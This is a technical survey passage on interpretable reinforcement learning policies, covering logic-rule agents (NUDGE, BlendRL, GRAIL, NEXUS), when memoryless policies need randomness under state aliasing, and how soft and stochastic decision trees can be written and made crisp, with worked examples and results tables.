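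NUDGE uses a trained neural network to narrow the search for rules. It starts with very general rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules whose action probabilities best match the network's. It scores each match by the dot product of the two sets of probabilities, averaged over recorded states and adjusted for how often the rule's conditions hold.

This measure slightly favours deterministic policies. For the car that steers left with probability 0.6, steers right with 0.3 and brakes with 0.1, a policy with the same probabilities has a dot product of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, while one that always steers left gets 0.60. The effect on the finished policy is probably limited, because NUDGE searches for rules for each action separately and then trains the weights on the reward.

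The guidance clearly helped, since NUDGE did better in Loot with 8 rules than an unguided version did with 40. The logic agents also adapted well to changes in the three games that the researchers built for these tests. In one, a fish had to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. When the game changed so that colour mattered instead of size, the researchers replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour", and the agent scored 3.26 without retraining. The neural agent scored −0.37, but nobody could edit it in the same way, so this mostly shows that rules are easy to edit. GetOut is a fairer comparison because neither agent changed. In a larger level with five enemies instead of one, NUDGE scored 3.60 and the neural agent −20.88. Both received lists of objects, so better input can't explain the difference, though it might for the concept-bottleneck agents.

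### How much of the behaviour do BlendRL's rules explain?

Rules are a clumsy way to describe dodging a coconut. BlendRL therefore runs two policies side by side. A neural network reads the pixels, a set of logic rules reads the list of objects, and the agent mixes their probabilities:

π(a|s) = β · π_neural(a|s) + (1 − β) · π_logic(a|s)

The mixing weight β changes from moment to moment, and further rules can determine it. In Kangaroo, the rule that favours the network when a monkey is nearby has weight 0.78, the rule that favours it when a coconut is nearby has weight 0.51, and the rule that favours the logic rules when nothing is nearby has weight 0.11. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the rules and the code for their conditions. Training adjusted the rules' weights but not their text, so only the weights reflect experience.

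On a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 100, the combination did much better than either kind of policy alone:

| Game | Network only (PPO) | Rules only (NUDGE) | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26.1 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 14.8 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 28.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

The mixture is equivalent to randomly picking the network with probability β or the rules with probability 1 − β, and then randomly drawing an action from whichever was picked. This makes it possible to calculate how much of an action's probability comes from the rules. Suppose a monkey is close, β is 0.7, and the probability of going right is 0.10 under the network and 0.47 under the rules. The overall probability is 0.07 + 0.14 = 0.21, and two thirds of it comes from the rules. Punching, however, had to come from the network, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell the language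 model that the kangaroo can punch.

Shindo and colleagues plotted the balance between the rules and the network over about 1,000 steps of play and found that the agents used both. Training encourages this with an entropy bonus that is largest when the mixing weight β is one half. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and shoots sharks, the agent shifted from the rules towards the network during training, as it improved and survived long enough to meet more enemies.

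The rules also explain the agent best when little is happening. They guide the kangaroo to a ladder when nothing is nearby, but the network takes over in danger, when people are most likely to want an explanation. BlendRL can provide a map of important pixels for those moments, but this has all the weaknesses of saliency maps. Replacing β with a hard choice, where the network acts alone whenever β is above 0.5, would at least show which part produced each action.

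Some hybrids use rules only as a training aid. In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026) multiply the probability of every action the rules recommend by up to 2, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If the rules recommend steering right, a factor of 2 raises the car's probability of doing so from 0.30 to 0.46. The boost shrinks to zero as training continues. This was the only method tested that came close to the best possible result in the hardest version of a key-and-door puzzle. But the finished policy is an ordinary neural network, and the rules that helped train it are no longer a reliable guide to its behaviour.

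### "Left of" in three games

In NUDGE and BlendRL, fixed pieces of code define relations such as "left of". Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, point out that a useful definition depends on the game:

- In Kangaroo, the player is "left of the ladder" only if both are on the same platform.
- In Seaquest, the submarine is "left of the diver" at any depth.
- In Skiing, what matters is whether the skier is left of the midpoint between the next two flags.

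GRAIL (Grounding Relational Agents through Interactive Learning) keeps BlendRL's design but learns these definitions. Each relation becomes a small neural network that takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, as fractions of the screen size, and outputs a truth value.

Reward alone is a poor signal for learning what a relation should mean. It affects a relation only through the rules that use it, so training favours whatever definition makes those rules score highest. "Left of the ladder" could come to mean "anywhere that going right earns points". This resembles concept leakage, which the concept-bottleneck agents avoided because the reward never changed their concepts. GRAIL's two inputs limit the unintended information a relation can encode, and they also let anyone draw the relation's complete meaning as a picture.

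To keep the names meaningful, a language model writes a generic definition of each relation as a short Python function. GRAIL compares it with the learned definition at 49 × 49 = 2,401 relative positions. If the language model's truth value at a position is q and the learned one is v, the penalty there is

−[q log v + (1 − q) log(1 − v)]

When q is 0.9, the penalty is 0.33 if v is also 0.9 and 2.08 if v is 0.1. Training then minimises

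L = L_policy + c · (1 − κt/T) · L_align

where L_policy is BlendRL's usual training loss, L_align is the average penalty, c sets its strength, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. With κ = 1 the penalty fades to zero by the end, and with κ = 0 it stays constant.

Training happens in two stages, because an agent can't tell which rules are useful before it knows what their terms mean. In the first stage, the researchers remove the enemies, switch off the neural policy, fix the rule weights and reward only major achievements. The average scores in this simplified setting were:

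| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o, used as written | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude, used as written | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward only | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL, starting from GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL, starting from Claude | 3,625 | 981 |
| No rules (neural network) | 1,045 | 453 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language model's definitions nor the reward was enough alone, but together they nearly matched the expert. In Seaquest, the reward alone did almost as well as the combination, so the alignment penalty mainly keeps the terms readable in that game. In Skiing, GRAIL did better than Claude's definitions used as written (−5,021 against −5,388) but slightly worse than GPT-4o's (−5,253 against −5,171).

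The penalty and the reward conflict. In Kangaroo, the agents reached more goals as their definitions moved away from the language model's, and training went faster when the penalty faded. But when the penalty was too weak, the definitions became inaccurate. "Left of the ladder" became true near a ladder on a different platform, and "on the ladder" was biased towards the top floor, probably because reaching the top earns a large reward.

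A learned relation can work well for the agent even though its name misleads the reader. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to mean left of the flag and some way uphill, since a skier has to steer before reaching the gate. To understand the rule, a reader has to look at the picture of the relation as well as its name.

In the second stage, the enemies return, the definitions stay fixed, and the neural policy and the mixing weights train from scratch. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude scored highest, at 8,155, but completed the level only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with expert definitions. In Seaquest, BlendRL scored highest, at 4,706, but never rescued a full set of six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so about once per game. Better definitions in the first stage didn't guarantee that the agent would pursue the goal in the second.

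GRAIL learns what "left of" means, but it is given the list of relations and the rules. It also gets object positions from the game's memory, so it learns the relations from accurate coordinates rather than from images.

### Learning the facts from frames

Another 2026 method, Gaze-guided Relational Imitation Learning (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*), is also called GRAIL but solves a different problem. Its agent learns by imitating a person instead of collecting rewards. Its facts do come from images, through a neural network that reads the raw frames and outputs a probability for each fact, such as "the player is close to an enemy". The network's training labels come from OCAtari, which reads the game's memory.

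The method learns only the weights of handwritten rules, by making the human player's recorded actions as probable as possible. A second network predicts where a person would look, and the method multiplies each fact's probability by the share of the predicted gaze that falls on the objects involved.

| Game | Neural imitation | Rules without gaze | Rules with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 306 | 2,519 | 6,308 |
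| Seaquest | 139 | 454 | 502 |
| Freeway | 29.7 | 24.6 | 30.0 |

Gaze made a large difference in Asterix, although scores varied widely (standard deviation 3,766). In Seaquest, the gain was small compared with the variation between games.

The gaze step makes the facts harder to interpret because it combines truth and relevance into a single number. If an enemy is close with probability 0.9 but the two objects attract only 20% of the gaze, the reasoner receives 0.18. A reader would think the enemy is probably far away, but it is probably close and a person would mostly ignore it. Storing the two values separately would make the policy easier to read without changing what it does.

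### NEXUS: rules for choosing a skill

A logic policy that controls every movement can become very long. One version of NUDGE for Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 conditions, including several for lining up a shot. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, present a method called NEXUS that uses rules only to choose between a few skills, each of which is a neural network. The rules for Seaquest are short:

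1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The agent reapplies the rules at every step. Each skill has its own reward function, such as a reward for picking up a diver. All the skills learn from the same recorded play, including steps where another skill was in control. NEXUS uses Q-learning and makes no random choices, so it largely avoids the problem of explaining them.

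The researchers count an average of 23.56 checks per decision for NUDGE and 3 for NEXUS. The NUDGE figure assumes that a reader goes through its rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies. But NUDGE combines all its rules, so working out its probabilities takes all 46 conditions. The NEXUS figure leaves out the neural skills, which nobody can work through by hand. The comparison shows that it is much easier to see why NEXUS chose to surface than why NUDGE moved up, although NUDGE's rules also explain the movement itself, which NEXUS leaves to its neural skills.

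In a second version of NEXUS, several skills can be eligible at once, and a neural network picks between them. The rules therefore explain less of the agent's behavior than they seem to. In Seaquest, fighting is always eligible. The agent chose to rescue divers in about 20% of all steps, which was 30% of the steps where rescuing was eligible. This means rescuing was eligible in about two thirds of all steps, so the network made the final choice in those steps and the rules alone determined the skill in at most a third.

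| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 550 | 33% |
| NEXUS, rules choose | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, rules and network choose | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |

Both versions of NEXUS pursued the games' stated goals much better than PPO, which mostly collected easy points. But BlendRL collected more divers on average in Seaquest and got further in Kangaroo, where figures above 100% presumably mean agents went on to the next level. BlendRL's Seaquest results also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 8.6 divers against 0.7 for the rule-based NEXUS. Emunds and colleagues attribute the strong results of BlendRL and NUDGE partly to the detailed knowledge that people built into their rules.

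NEXUS needs less of this knowledge, but it still needs some. GPT-4o proposed the skills, reward functions and rules for the Atari games, and the researchers then set thresholds, reordered priorities and rebalanced rewards by hand. With all enemies removed from Seaquest, the version of NEXUS in which rules choose the skill collected 41 divers, while PPO collected 4.7. In Kangaroo, however, the same kind of change lowered level completion from 84% to 52%.

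NEXUS doesn't learn from images, because both its rules and its neural skills receive descriptions of the objects, on the assumption that an accurate detector exists. To test this assumption, the researchers made the agent miss each object 10% of the time and added errors of about 3 pixels. In Seaquest, agents trained on perfect descriptions lost much of their score, though the rule-based versions still rescued a fair number of divers. Agents trained with the errors lost little. The test was fairly lenient, because a missed object kept its last known position instead of disappearing.

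The lower level of such a hierarchy can be a controller based on a physical model instead of a neural network. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated care robot in which a logical planner chooses tasks, such as delivering medication, and a controller of this kind works out the movements. Engineers can inspect both levels, but the design requires a good model of how the robot moves, and nobody has an equivalent model for dodging coconuts.

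## When is it better for an interpretable policy to act at random?

The kangaroo that sometimes walked away from its ladder gained nothing by acting at random. A policy never needs to act at random if its input includes everything relevant about its situation. In a fully observed MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy without memory does at least as well as any other policy. This result follows from work by Bellman and Howard around 1960, and *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives a geometric proof.

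Moving all the probability to the best action in a state never lowers the expected return, because that return is a weighted average of the actions' returns, and an average can't exceed its largest member. Suppose the return is 10 if the car steers left, 8 if it steers right and 3 if it brakes. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average return is 8.7, compared with 10 if the car always steers left.

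However, the most probable action may not be the best one. If steering right were worth 10 and steering left 8, the car would earn 8.1 on average with its usual probabilities, but only 8 by always taking its most probable action, steering left. The theorem guarantees that a good deterministic policy exists, but determinisation may not find it.

### A corridor where every cell looks the same

Among policies without memory, stochastic ones can do much better than deterministic ones when different states look the same, a problem called state aliasing. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed this and proposed including stochastic policies in the search.

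A standard textbook example is a corridor of three cells with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts in the first cell and receives a reward of −1 for every step. It has two actions, "left" and "right". In the first and last cells, each action moves the agent in the named direction, except that "left" in the first cell leaves it where it is. In the middle cell the actions are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left. All three cells look identical to the agent.

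An agent that always chooses "right" moves back and forth between the first two cells forever. One that always chooses "left" never leaves the first cell. Now let the agent choose "right" with probability p, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the expected returns from the three cells:

v₁ = −1 + p·v₂ + (1 − p)·v₁

v₂ = −1 + p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1 − p)·v₂

The first equation simplifies to v₁ = v₂ − 1/p. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives v₂ = −(3 − p)/(p(1 − p)), and therefore

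v₁ = −(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p))

The return is highest where p² − 4p + 2 = 0, so p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The agent then needs 11.7 steps on average. Tossing a fair coin is almost as good, at 12 steps. But an agent that chooses "right" 95% of the time needs 44 steps, and one that chooses "left" 95% of the time needs 82, so adding a little random exploration to a fixed choice works much worse than using the right probabilities.

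### Why aliasing alone is not enough

Randomness helps in the corridor because the agent keeps coming back to the same observation and would repeat the same mistake each time if its choice were fixed. Choosing at random eventually gets it out.

When a decision comes up only once, acting at random is never better than the best single action, because the expected return of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected returns of its actions. Suppose the car knows that there is an obstacle ahead but not which side it is on, and both sides are equally likely. The reward is 10 for steering to the free side, −100 for hitting the obstacle and −5 for braking. Steering left, steering right and every mixture of the two have an expected return of −45, so the car should always brake.

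With full information, the car would never brake here. Montúfar and colleagues give a similar example, in which the best action under aliasing is one an agent would never choose if it knew the true state. So a cautious action in a readable policy, like a random one, can mean that the policy can't distinguish two situations.

### Where a policy needs randomness

Even in a partially observed problem, a policy needs randomness only at observations that several states can produce. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) proves that for any policy without memory, some other memoryless policy earns at least as much and is deterministic at every observation that only one state can produce. Montúfar and colleagues had already proved this by a different method.

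The newer proof varies the action probabilities at one observation and keeps the rest of the policy fixed. The expected return is then a ratio of two polynomials whose degree is at most the number of states that can produce the observation. If only one state can produce it, both polynomials are linear. A ratio of two linear functions has no peak between its end points, so a single action is best. In the corridor, three states produce the same observation, and the formula for v₁ has p² in its denominator. Its peak lies between always "left" and always "right".

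The amount of randomness a policy needs is also limited. A deterministic policy gives a positive probability to one action per observation. If U observations are ambiguous and there are A actions, some optimal policy without memory has at most U(A − 1) positive probabilities beyond these, and some problems require that many. In an example maze from Montúfar and colleagues, the agent has four actions and can make ten different observations, two of which are ambiguous. The limit is therefore 2 × 3 = 6, compared with 30 for an unrestricted policy.

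Müller and Montúfar also cite a result showing that, at each observation, a policy never needs to mix more actions than there are states that could have produced that observation. If only two states could have produced it, the policy needs at most two actions there, so a reader has at most two probabilities to think about.

### A small tree creates its own aliasing

A decision tree treats all situations that reach a given leaf the same way, even if their sensor readings differ. A concept bottleneck likewise merges situations that have the same concept values. Making a policy interpretable can therefore create a need for randomness that the original task did not have.

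The corridor shows how this happens. Suppose the agent can now see its cell number, so the task is fully observed, but its policy has to be a small tree. The table gives the best policy for each way of dividing up the cells.

| What the tree can tell apart | Leaves | Best policy | Average steps | Best deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | "Right" 59% of the time | 11.7 | Never arrives |
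| The first cell from the others | 2 | First cell: "right"; others: "right" 50% of the time | 9 | Never arrives |
| The last cell from the others | 2 | Last cell: "right"; others: "right" 41% of the time | 6.8 | Never arrives |
| The middle cell from the others | 2 | Middle cell: "left"; others: "right" | 3 | 3 |
| All three cells | 3 | "Right", "left", "right" | 3 | 3 |

A tree that compares the cell number with one threshold can separate either the first cell or the last cell from the other two. Either way, the best policy is random at the leaf that holds two cells and deterministic at the leaf that holds one, as the theorem requires. A tree with a concept for "middle cell" also has two leaves but needs no randomness, because the two cells it merges need the same action. Whether a leaf combines situations that need different actions matters more than the number of leaves.

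The theorems prove that merging situations can make a random policy the best one, but not how often this happens in the trees that people build. VIPER's trees got perfect scores in Pong and at balancing a pole without any randomness. To measure how much randomness helps, researchers would have to compare the best stochastic tree of a given size with the best deterministic one. Finding either may be difficult. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

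### Learning a tree with the state hidden

Topin and colleagues make the link between decision trees and partial observability explicit. Their iterative bounding MDP extends the original task with actions that ask questions about the state. The agent knows only a lower and an upper bound for each feature, with all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. At the start of each decision, every feature has bounds of 0 and 1.
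2. The agent can compare a feature with a threshold, for a small penalty. If the distance to an obstacle is 0.23 and the agent compares it with 0.5, the upper bound for distance falls to 0.5.
3. The agent can ask more questions or take an action in the original task. After an action, the task moves on and all the bounds return to 0 and 1.

If the policy depends only on the bounds, it is a decision tree. Each set of bounds is a node, each question is a split and each action in the original task is a leaf. To print the tree, a program looks up the policy's choice at the starting bounds, then follows both answers to each question until every branch ends in an action. Even when a neural network learns the policy, the printed tree represents that policy exactly, unlike a distilled tree.

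A tree trained directly can adapt to its own limits. In one test, a car drives 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10% less reward, and hitting a pothole in either of the others carries a penalty of 5. With tree depth limited, VIPER still trained its trees to imitate an expert that dodges potholes, and they hit many of them. The directly trained trees used the first lane wherever they were too small to keep track of the potholes. This is again the cautious response to aliasing. Random leaves could not have helped, because the choice of lane doesn't affect how far the car moves, so the return is a weighted average of the returns from each lane.

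The policy must choose without seeing the true state, which makes the training problem partially observed even when the original task is not. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, point out that an ordinary tree also requires a deterministic policy with no memory. A partially observed problem may not have an optimal policy of this kind. The usual training methods are actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates returns. These methods optimise a stochastic policy, although the tree requires a deterministic one.

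Kohler and colleagues tested two such methods on seven tiny classification tasks. Each had 16 data points and two features, and a tree of depth two could classify every point correctly. Neither method consistently found the best tree, but a version that replaced both networks with tables and calculated everything exactly did. Using a network for either the actor or the critic made the results worse. The agents often stopped asking questions, since each question is penalized and helps only if the right steps follow.

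A deterministic tree was optimal in every task, so these trees didn't need randomness. The experiments show how hard it can be to learn a simple tree when the policy can't see the state. Müller and Montúfar describe one general reason. In a fully observed problem, any policy can be changed gradually into an optimal one without the return ever falling. In a partially observed problem, small improvements can lead to a policy that is better than all its neighbours but far from the best.

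Kohler and colleagues avoided this problem for classification. The data points that reach a node depend only on the dataset and the earlier questions, not on the labels the tree assigns. The bounds can therefore serve as the state of a new, fully observed problem, and the classical theorem guarantees an optimal deterministic tree. This approach fails for control tasks because the agent's actions affect which states it meets next and therefore which states reach each leaf. Kohler and colleagues left the control case as an open problem.

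In the methods they tested, the critic receives the full state during training and only the actor is restricted to the bounds. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) have since proved that, for actors and critics based on weighted sums of features, this arrangement avoids errors that aliasing would otherwise add to the critic's estimates. The finished policy still doesn't receive the full state, so it may still need to act cautiously or at random.

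### Images the agent has not learned to read

An agent can be uncertain about an image that contains all the necessary information if the agent hasn't seen enough similar images. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) demonstrates this with pictures of clothing. The agent must name the item in a picture, and each time it is wrong it loses 1 point of reward and guesses again. The task is fully observed, so standard training leads to a deterministic policy. On a new picture, that policy either guesses correctly at once or repeats the same wrong answer until the episode ends.

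Suppose the agent should believe, given its training, that a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. Its options are:

- Always guess "shirt". In 36% of cases the agent never finds the answer.
- Guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, here 0.57 and 0.43. The agent makes 0.96 wrong guesses on average.
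- Remember failed guesses and try the next most likely answer. The agent makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average.

Acting at random avoids the worst outcome here, but using memory works better. In one experiment, a deep Q-network did as well on the training pictures as a version that guessed randomly after a first mistake and a version that worked by elimination, but it did worse than both on new pictures.

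The same problem can affect a readable policy that gets its concepts from images. If a network always mistakes the corridor's middle cell for an ordinary one, the rule "left in the middle cell, otherwise right" sends the agent back and forth forever, even though the rule itself is correct and easy to read.

Adding randomness everywhere is not a reliable remedy. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general methods such as an entropy bonus can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy, because the amount of randomness they add does not depend on how uncertain the agent should be. In a maze, for instance, the best policy may act deterministically in familiar places and explore at random in unfamiliar ones.

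### What memory and better concepts cost the reader

In the corridor, an agent that remembers only its last action can follow a deterministic rule that starts with "right" and then alternates between "left" and "right". It reaches the goal in three steps from the first cell, five from the middle and one from the last. The rule is as short as "right 59% of the time" and almost four times as fast from the usual starting point.

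Memory is not always so easy to read. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which a sign at the start shows whether the goal is up or down at the far junction. The corridor from the start to the junction has 2n cells that look the same. An agent that remembers a fixed number of recent steps needs to remember more than 2n of them to recall the sign at the junction. For a corridor of 20 cells, the policy's input would be a list of more than 20 observations and actions.

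A clock that repeatedly counts 0, 1, 2 is enough for a corridor of any length. If the goal is up, the agent sets off immediately, and if it is down, the agent waits one step first. It then walks with a regular pause, so that it reaches the junction when the clock shows 1 if the goal is up and 2 if the goal is down. At the junction, the agent goes up if the clock shows 1 and down if it shows 2.

This policy is tiny and deterministic, but someone who reads only the rule at the junction could not tell why the time determines the direction. The clock reading encodes the sign's message, much like a leaky concept. To understand the policy, the reader has to trace the whole journey.

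A clock can also help where randomness doesn't. In another example by Sinha and colleagues, the agent moves along an endless row of cells and sees only whether its cell number is odd or even. One of two actions takes it forward, and the other sends it back to the start. The highest possible return is 10, but the best deterministic policy without memory or a clock gets 4.02, and random choices make almost no difference. A clock with three values raises the return to 7.48 and one with five raises it to 8.81, but one with four raises it only to 6.18, so a more complicated policy isn't necessarily better.

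Müller and Montúfar note that a policy with limited memory can be treated as a memoryless policy that observes the memory's contents as part of its input. Each yes-or-no item in memory can therefore double the number of cases a reader has to consider. If the policy still can't tell some situations apart, it may also benefit from acting at random.

Better concepts, when available, make a policy easier to understand than randomness does. With "middle cell" as a concept, the corridor policy is short, deterministic and as fast as possible, though the concept requires extra labelling and may be recognised incorrectly. Acting at random needs no additional information, but it takes the corridor agent almost nine extra steps. Randomness seems most justified when the agent can't get the missing information from its past or its sensors.

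### Playing against someone who adapts

Against an opponent, a policy may need randomness even if it can see everything. Take a penalty kick where the kicker always scores if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. If the goalkeeper guesses correctly, the kicker scores with 40% of shots to the left and 60% of shots to the right. A kicker who always shoots right will score 60% of the time once the goalkeeper notices. One who shoots left with probability 0.4 scores 76% of the time, whichever way the goalkeeper dives:

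- If the goalkeeper dives left: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.76
- If the goalkeeper dives right: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76

This doesn't contradict the classical theorem, because an MDP assumes that the environment's probabilities stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts. If the goalkeeper tossed a coin each time, always shooting right would score 80% and no mixture would do better. The built-in opponent in Atari Pong follows a fixed program, so an agent playing against it has no strategic reason to randomise.

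Memory and better concepts can't replace this kind of randomness, because the kicker isn't missing any information about the present situation. A regular pattern would be worse than random choices, because the goalkeeper could learn it. Randomness matters even more when the policy is readable, because anyone who can read a deterministic policy can predict its next move. But a goalkeeper who knows that the kicker shoots left 40% of the time still can't keep the chance of a goal below 76%.

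## How can a stochastic policy be written in a readable form?

The penalty taker's policy, "shoot left with probability 0.4", fits on one line. A policy for an agent that meets many situations must also specify, in a readable way, which probabilities apply in each. Researchers have proposed three main forms, which differ in where they put the randomness.

| Form | Where the randomness is | What a reader has to keep in mind |
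|---|---|---|
| Tree with probabilities in its leaves | In the choice of action at the end of a path | One path and one probability per action |
| Soft tree | In the branches as well as the leaves | Every leaf and its weight |
| Blend of simple experts | In noise around a blended action | Every nearby expert and the size of the noise |

### Probabilities in the leaves

The first form is an ordinary decision tree whose leaves store a probability for every action. Saulières lists such trees alongside those whose leaves hold a single action or estimated returns. If a few tests on the car's observation lead to a leaf with 0.6 for left, 0.3 for right and 0.1 for brake, the results of those tests fully explain why those probabilities apply.

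These leaves take longer to read than leaves that each give a single action. A tree with 16 leaves contains 32 independent probabilities if there are three actions, and 272 if there are 18, as on a full Atari controller.

Some trees calculate the probabilities in each leaf from a formula. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier tree of this kind, which has weighted sums and a softmax in its leaves, as not directly interpretable. The paper's own tree stores an estimated return for each action and picks the action with the highest one. The objection seems fair for formulas with many terms, but a reader can work through a formula with two or three.

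### Working a soft tree by hand

Gradient-based training can't easily adjust an ordinary tree, because moving a threshold slightly either changes nothing or sends a situation down a different branch. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used PPO to train soft trees. Each split computes a number between 0 and 1,

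μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

where β·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, φ is the threshold and α controls how sharp the transition is. One branch gets the share μ and the other gets 1 − μ. A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path, and the policy is the weighted average of the probabilities in all the leaves.

Suppose a soft tree for the car has two splits. The first tests whether the gap beside the obstacle is wider than 2 metres, with α = 2.5. The second tests whether the obstacle is right of the lane's centre, with α = 2. The gap is 3.1 metres wide and the obstacle is 0.4 metres right of centre.

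1. At the first split, 2.5 × (3.1 − 2) = 2.75, so μ = 0.94. The "stop" leaf gets the other 0.06.
2. At the second split, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so μ = 0.69.
3. The "pass on the left" leaf gets 0.94 × 0.69 = 0.65, and the "pass on the right" leaf gets 0.94 × 0.31 = 0.29.
4. Averaging the leaves with these weights gives the policy.

| Leaf | Weight | Left | Right | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
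| Pass on the right | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Stop | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Policy | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The car steers right 30% of the time, but someone who treats the splits as ordinary yes-or-no questions would answer yes twice, arrive at "pass on the left", and expect 5%. Almost nine tenths of the 30% comes from a different leaf. Every leaf contributes to every decision because μ is never exactly 0 or 1, so a reader of a full soft tree with seven levels of splits has to add up 128 leaves.

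The agent could also draw a branch at random at each split and then draw an action from the leaf it reaches. The overall action probabilities would be the same, and each decision would follow a single path through the tree. But that path would be partly random, so two identical situations could lead to different paths.

Silva and colleagues had a theoretical reason for using policy gradients, which make these trees stochastic. They analysed a row of four states in which the best threshold was 2.5. With Q-learning, the total update to the threshold was zero at five values, only one of them correct, so training could get stuck at a bad threshold. With policy gradients, the update was zero only at about 2.465.

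*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) uses soft trees to describe how doctors make decisions, such as whether to order a brain scan for a patient who may have dementia. The probabilities are useful here because doctors may treat similar patients differently. To keep the result readable, the method uses only the leaf with the largest weight. For the car, this would give 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 instead of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This difference should be smaller in POETREE, because its training scores each leaf's predictions separately, not just their average. To keep a memory of the patient's history, its trees also carry a list of learned numbers from one visit to the next, but these numbers have no ready-made names.

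### Making a soft tree crisp

Silva and colleagues didn't expect people to read the soft trees directly. After training, they converted each one into an ordinary, "crisp" tree in three steps:

1. Each split keeps only the input with the largest weight.
2. A hard threshold replaces the gradual transition.
3. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

Any of these steps can change what the agent does. Suppose a split tests whether 0.6 × offset + 0.5 × drift is above 0.3. If only the first input is kept, the test becomes whether the offset is above 0.5. With an offset of 0.4 and a drift of 0.3, the original test passes because the sum is 0.39, but the new test fails. The largest weight may also be largest only because of the choice of units, since measuring an input in centimetres instead of metres divides its weight by 100.

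In the earlier example, the second step raises the probability of steering left from 0.60 to 0.90, and the third raises it to 1.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, made the same kind of conversion with their own soft trees. Higher scores are better in every task:

| Task | Soft, Silva and colleagues | Crisp | Soft, Marton and colleagues | Crisp |
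|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 128 |
| Lunar landing | 97.9 | −88.0 | −124 | −221 |
| Tracking wildfires | −32.0 | −36.4 | – | – |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | – | – |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | – | – | −77 | −205 |
| Pendulum | – | – | −310 | −1,343 |

The performance lost in conversion varies widely, even for the same task. Silva and colleagues reported results for their best agents, which may be why their pole-balancing tree lost almost none.

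All three changes happen at once, so these figures don't isolate the loss from determinisation. A cleaner experiment would first make the splits crisp while keeping the probabilities in the leaves, and then determinise the leaves. The loss from the last step probably depends on how concentrated the probabilities in each leaf already are on one action. In a soft tree for pole balancing in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one action was clearly the most probable in every leaf but one. Determinisation would change little at those leaves, but at the remaining one it would fix a single action where none was clearly more probable.

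### Training with crisp splits from the start

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) argues that after such a conversion, people read a different policy from the one that reinforcement learning produced. It therefore uses a tree that stays readable during training, so no conversion is needed.

SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, does this with a straight-through gradient. The tree rounds every split to 0 or 1 when the agent acts, but the training algorithm ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. If a split computes 0.69, the agent takes the "yes" branch, but training can still adjust the threshold as if the transition were gradual. Training remains delicate because changing a split near the top redirects many situations at once. SYMPOL therefore collects more and more experience between updates, ending with 128 times the initial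 amount.

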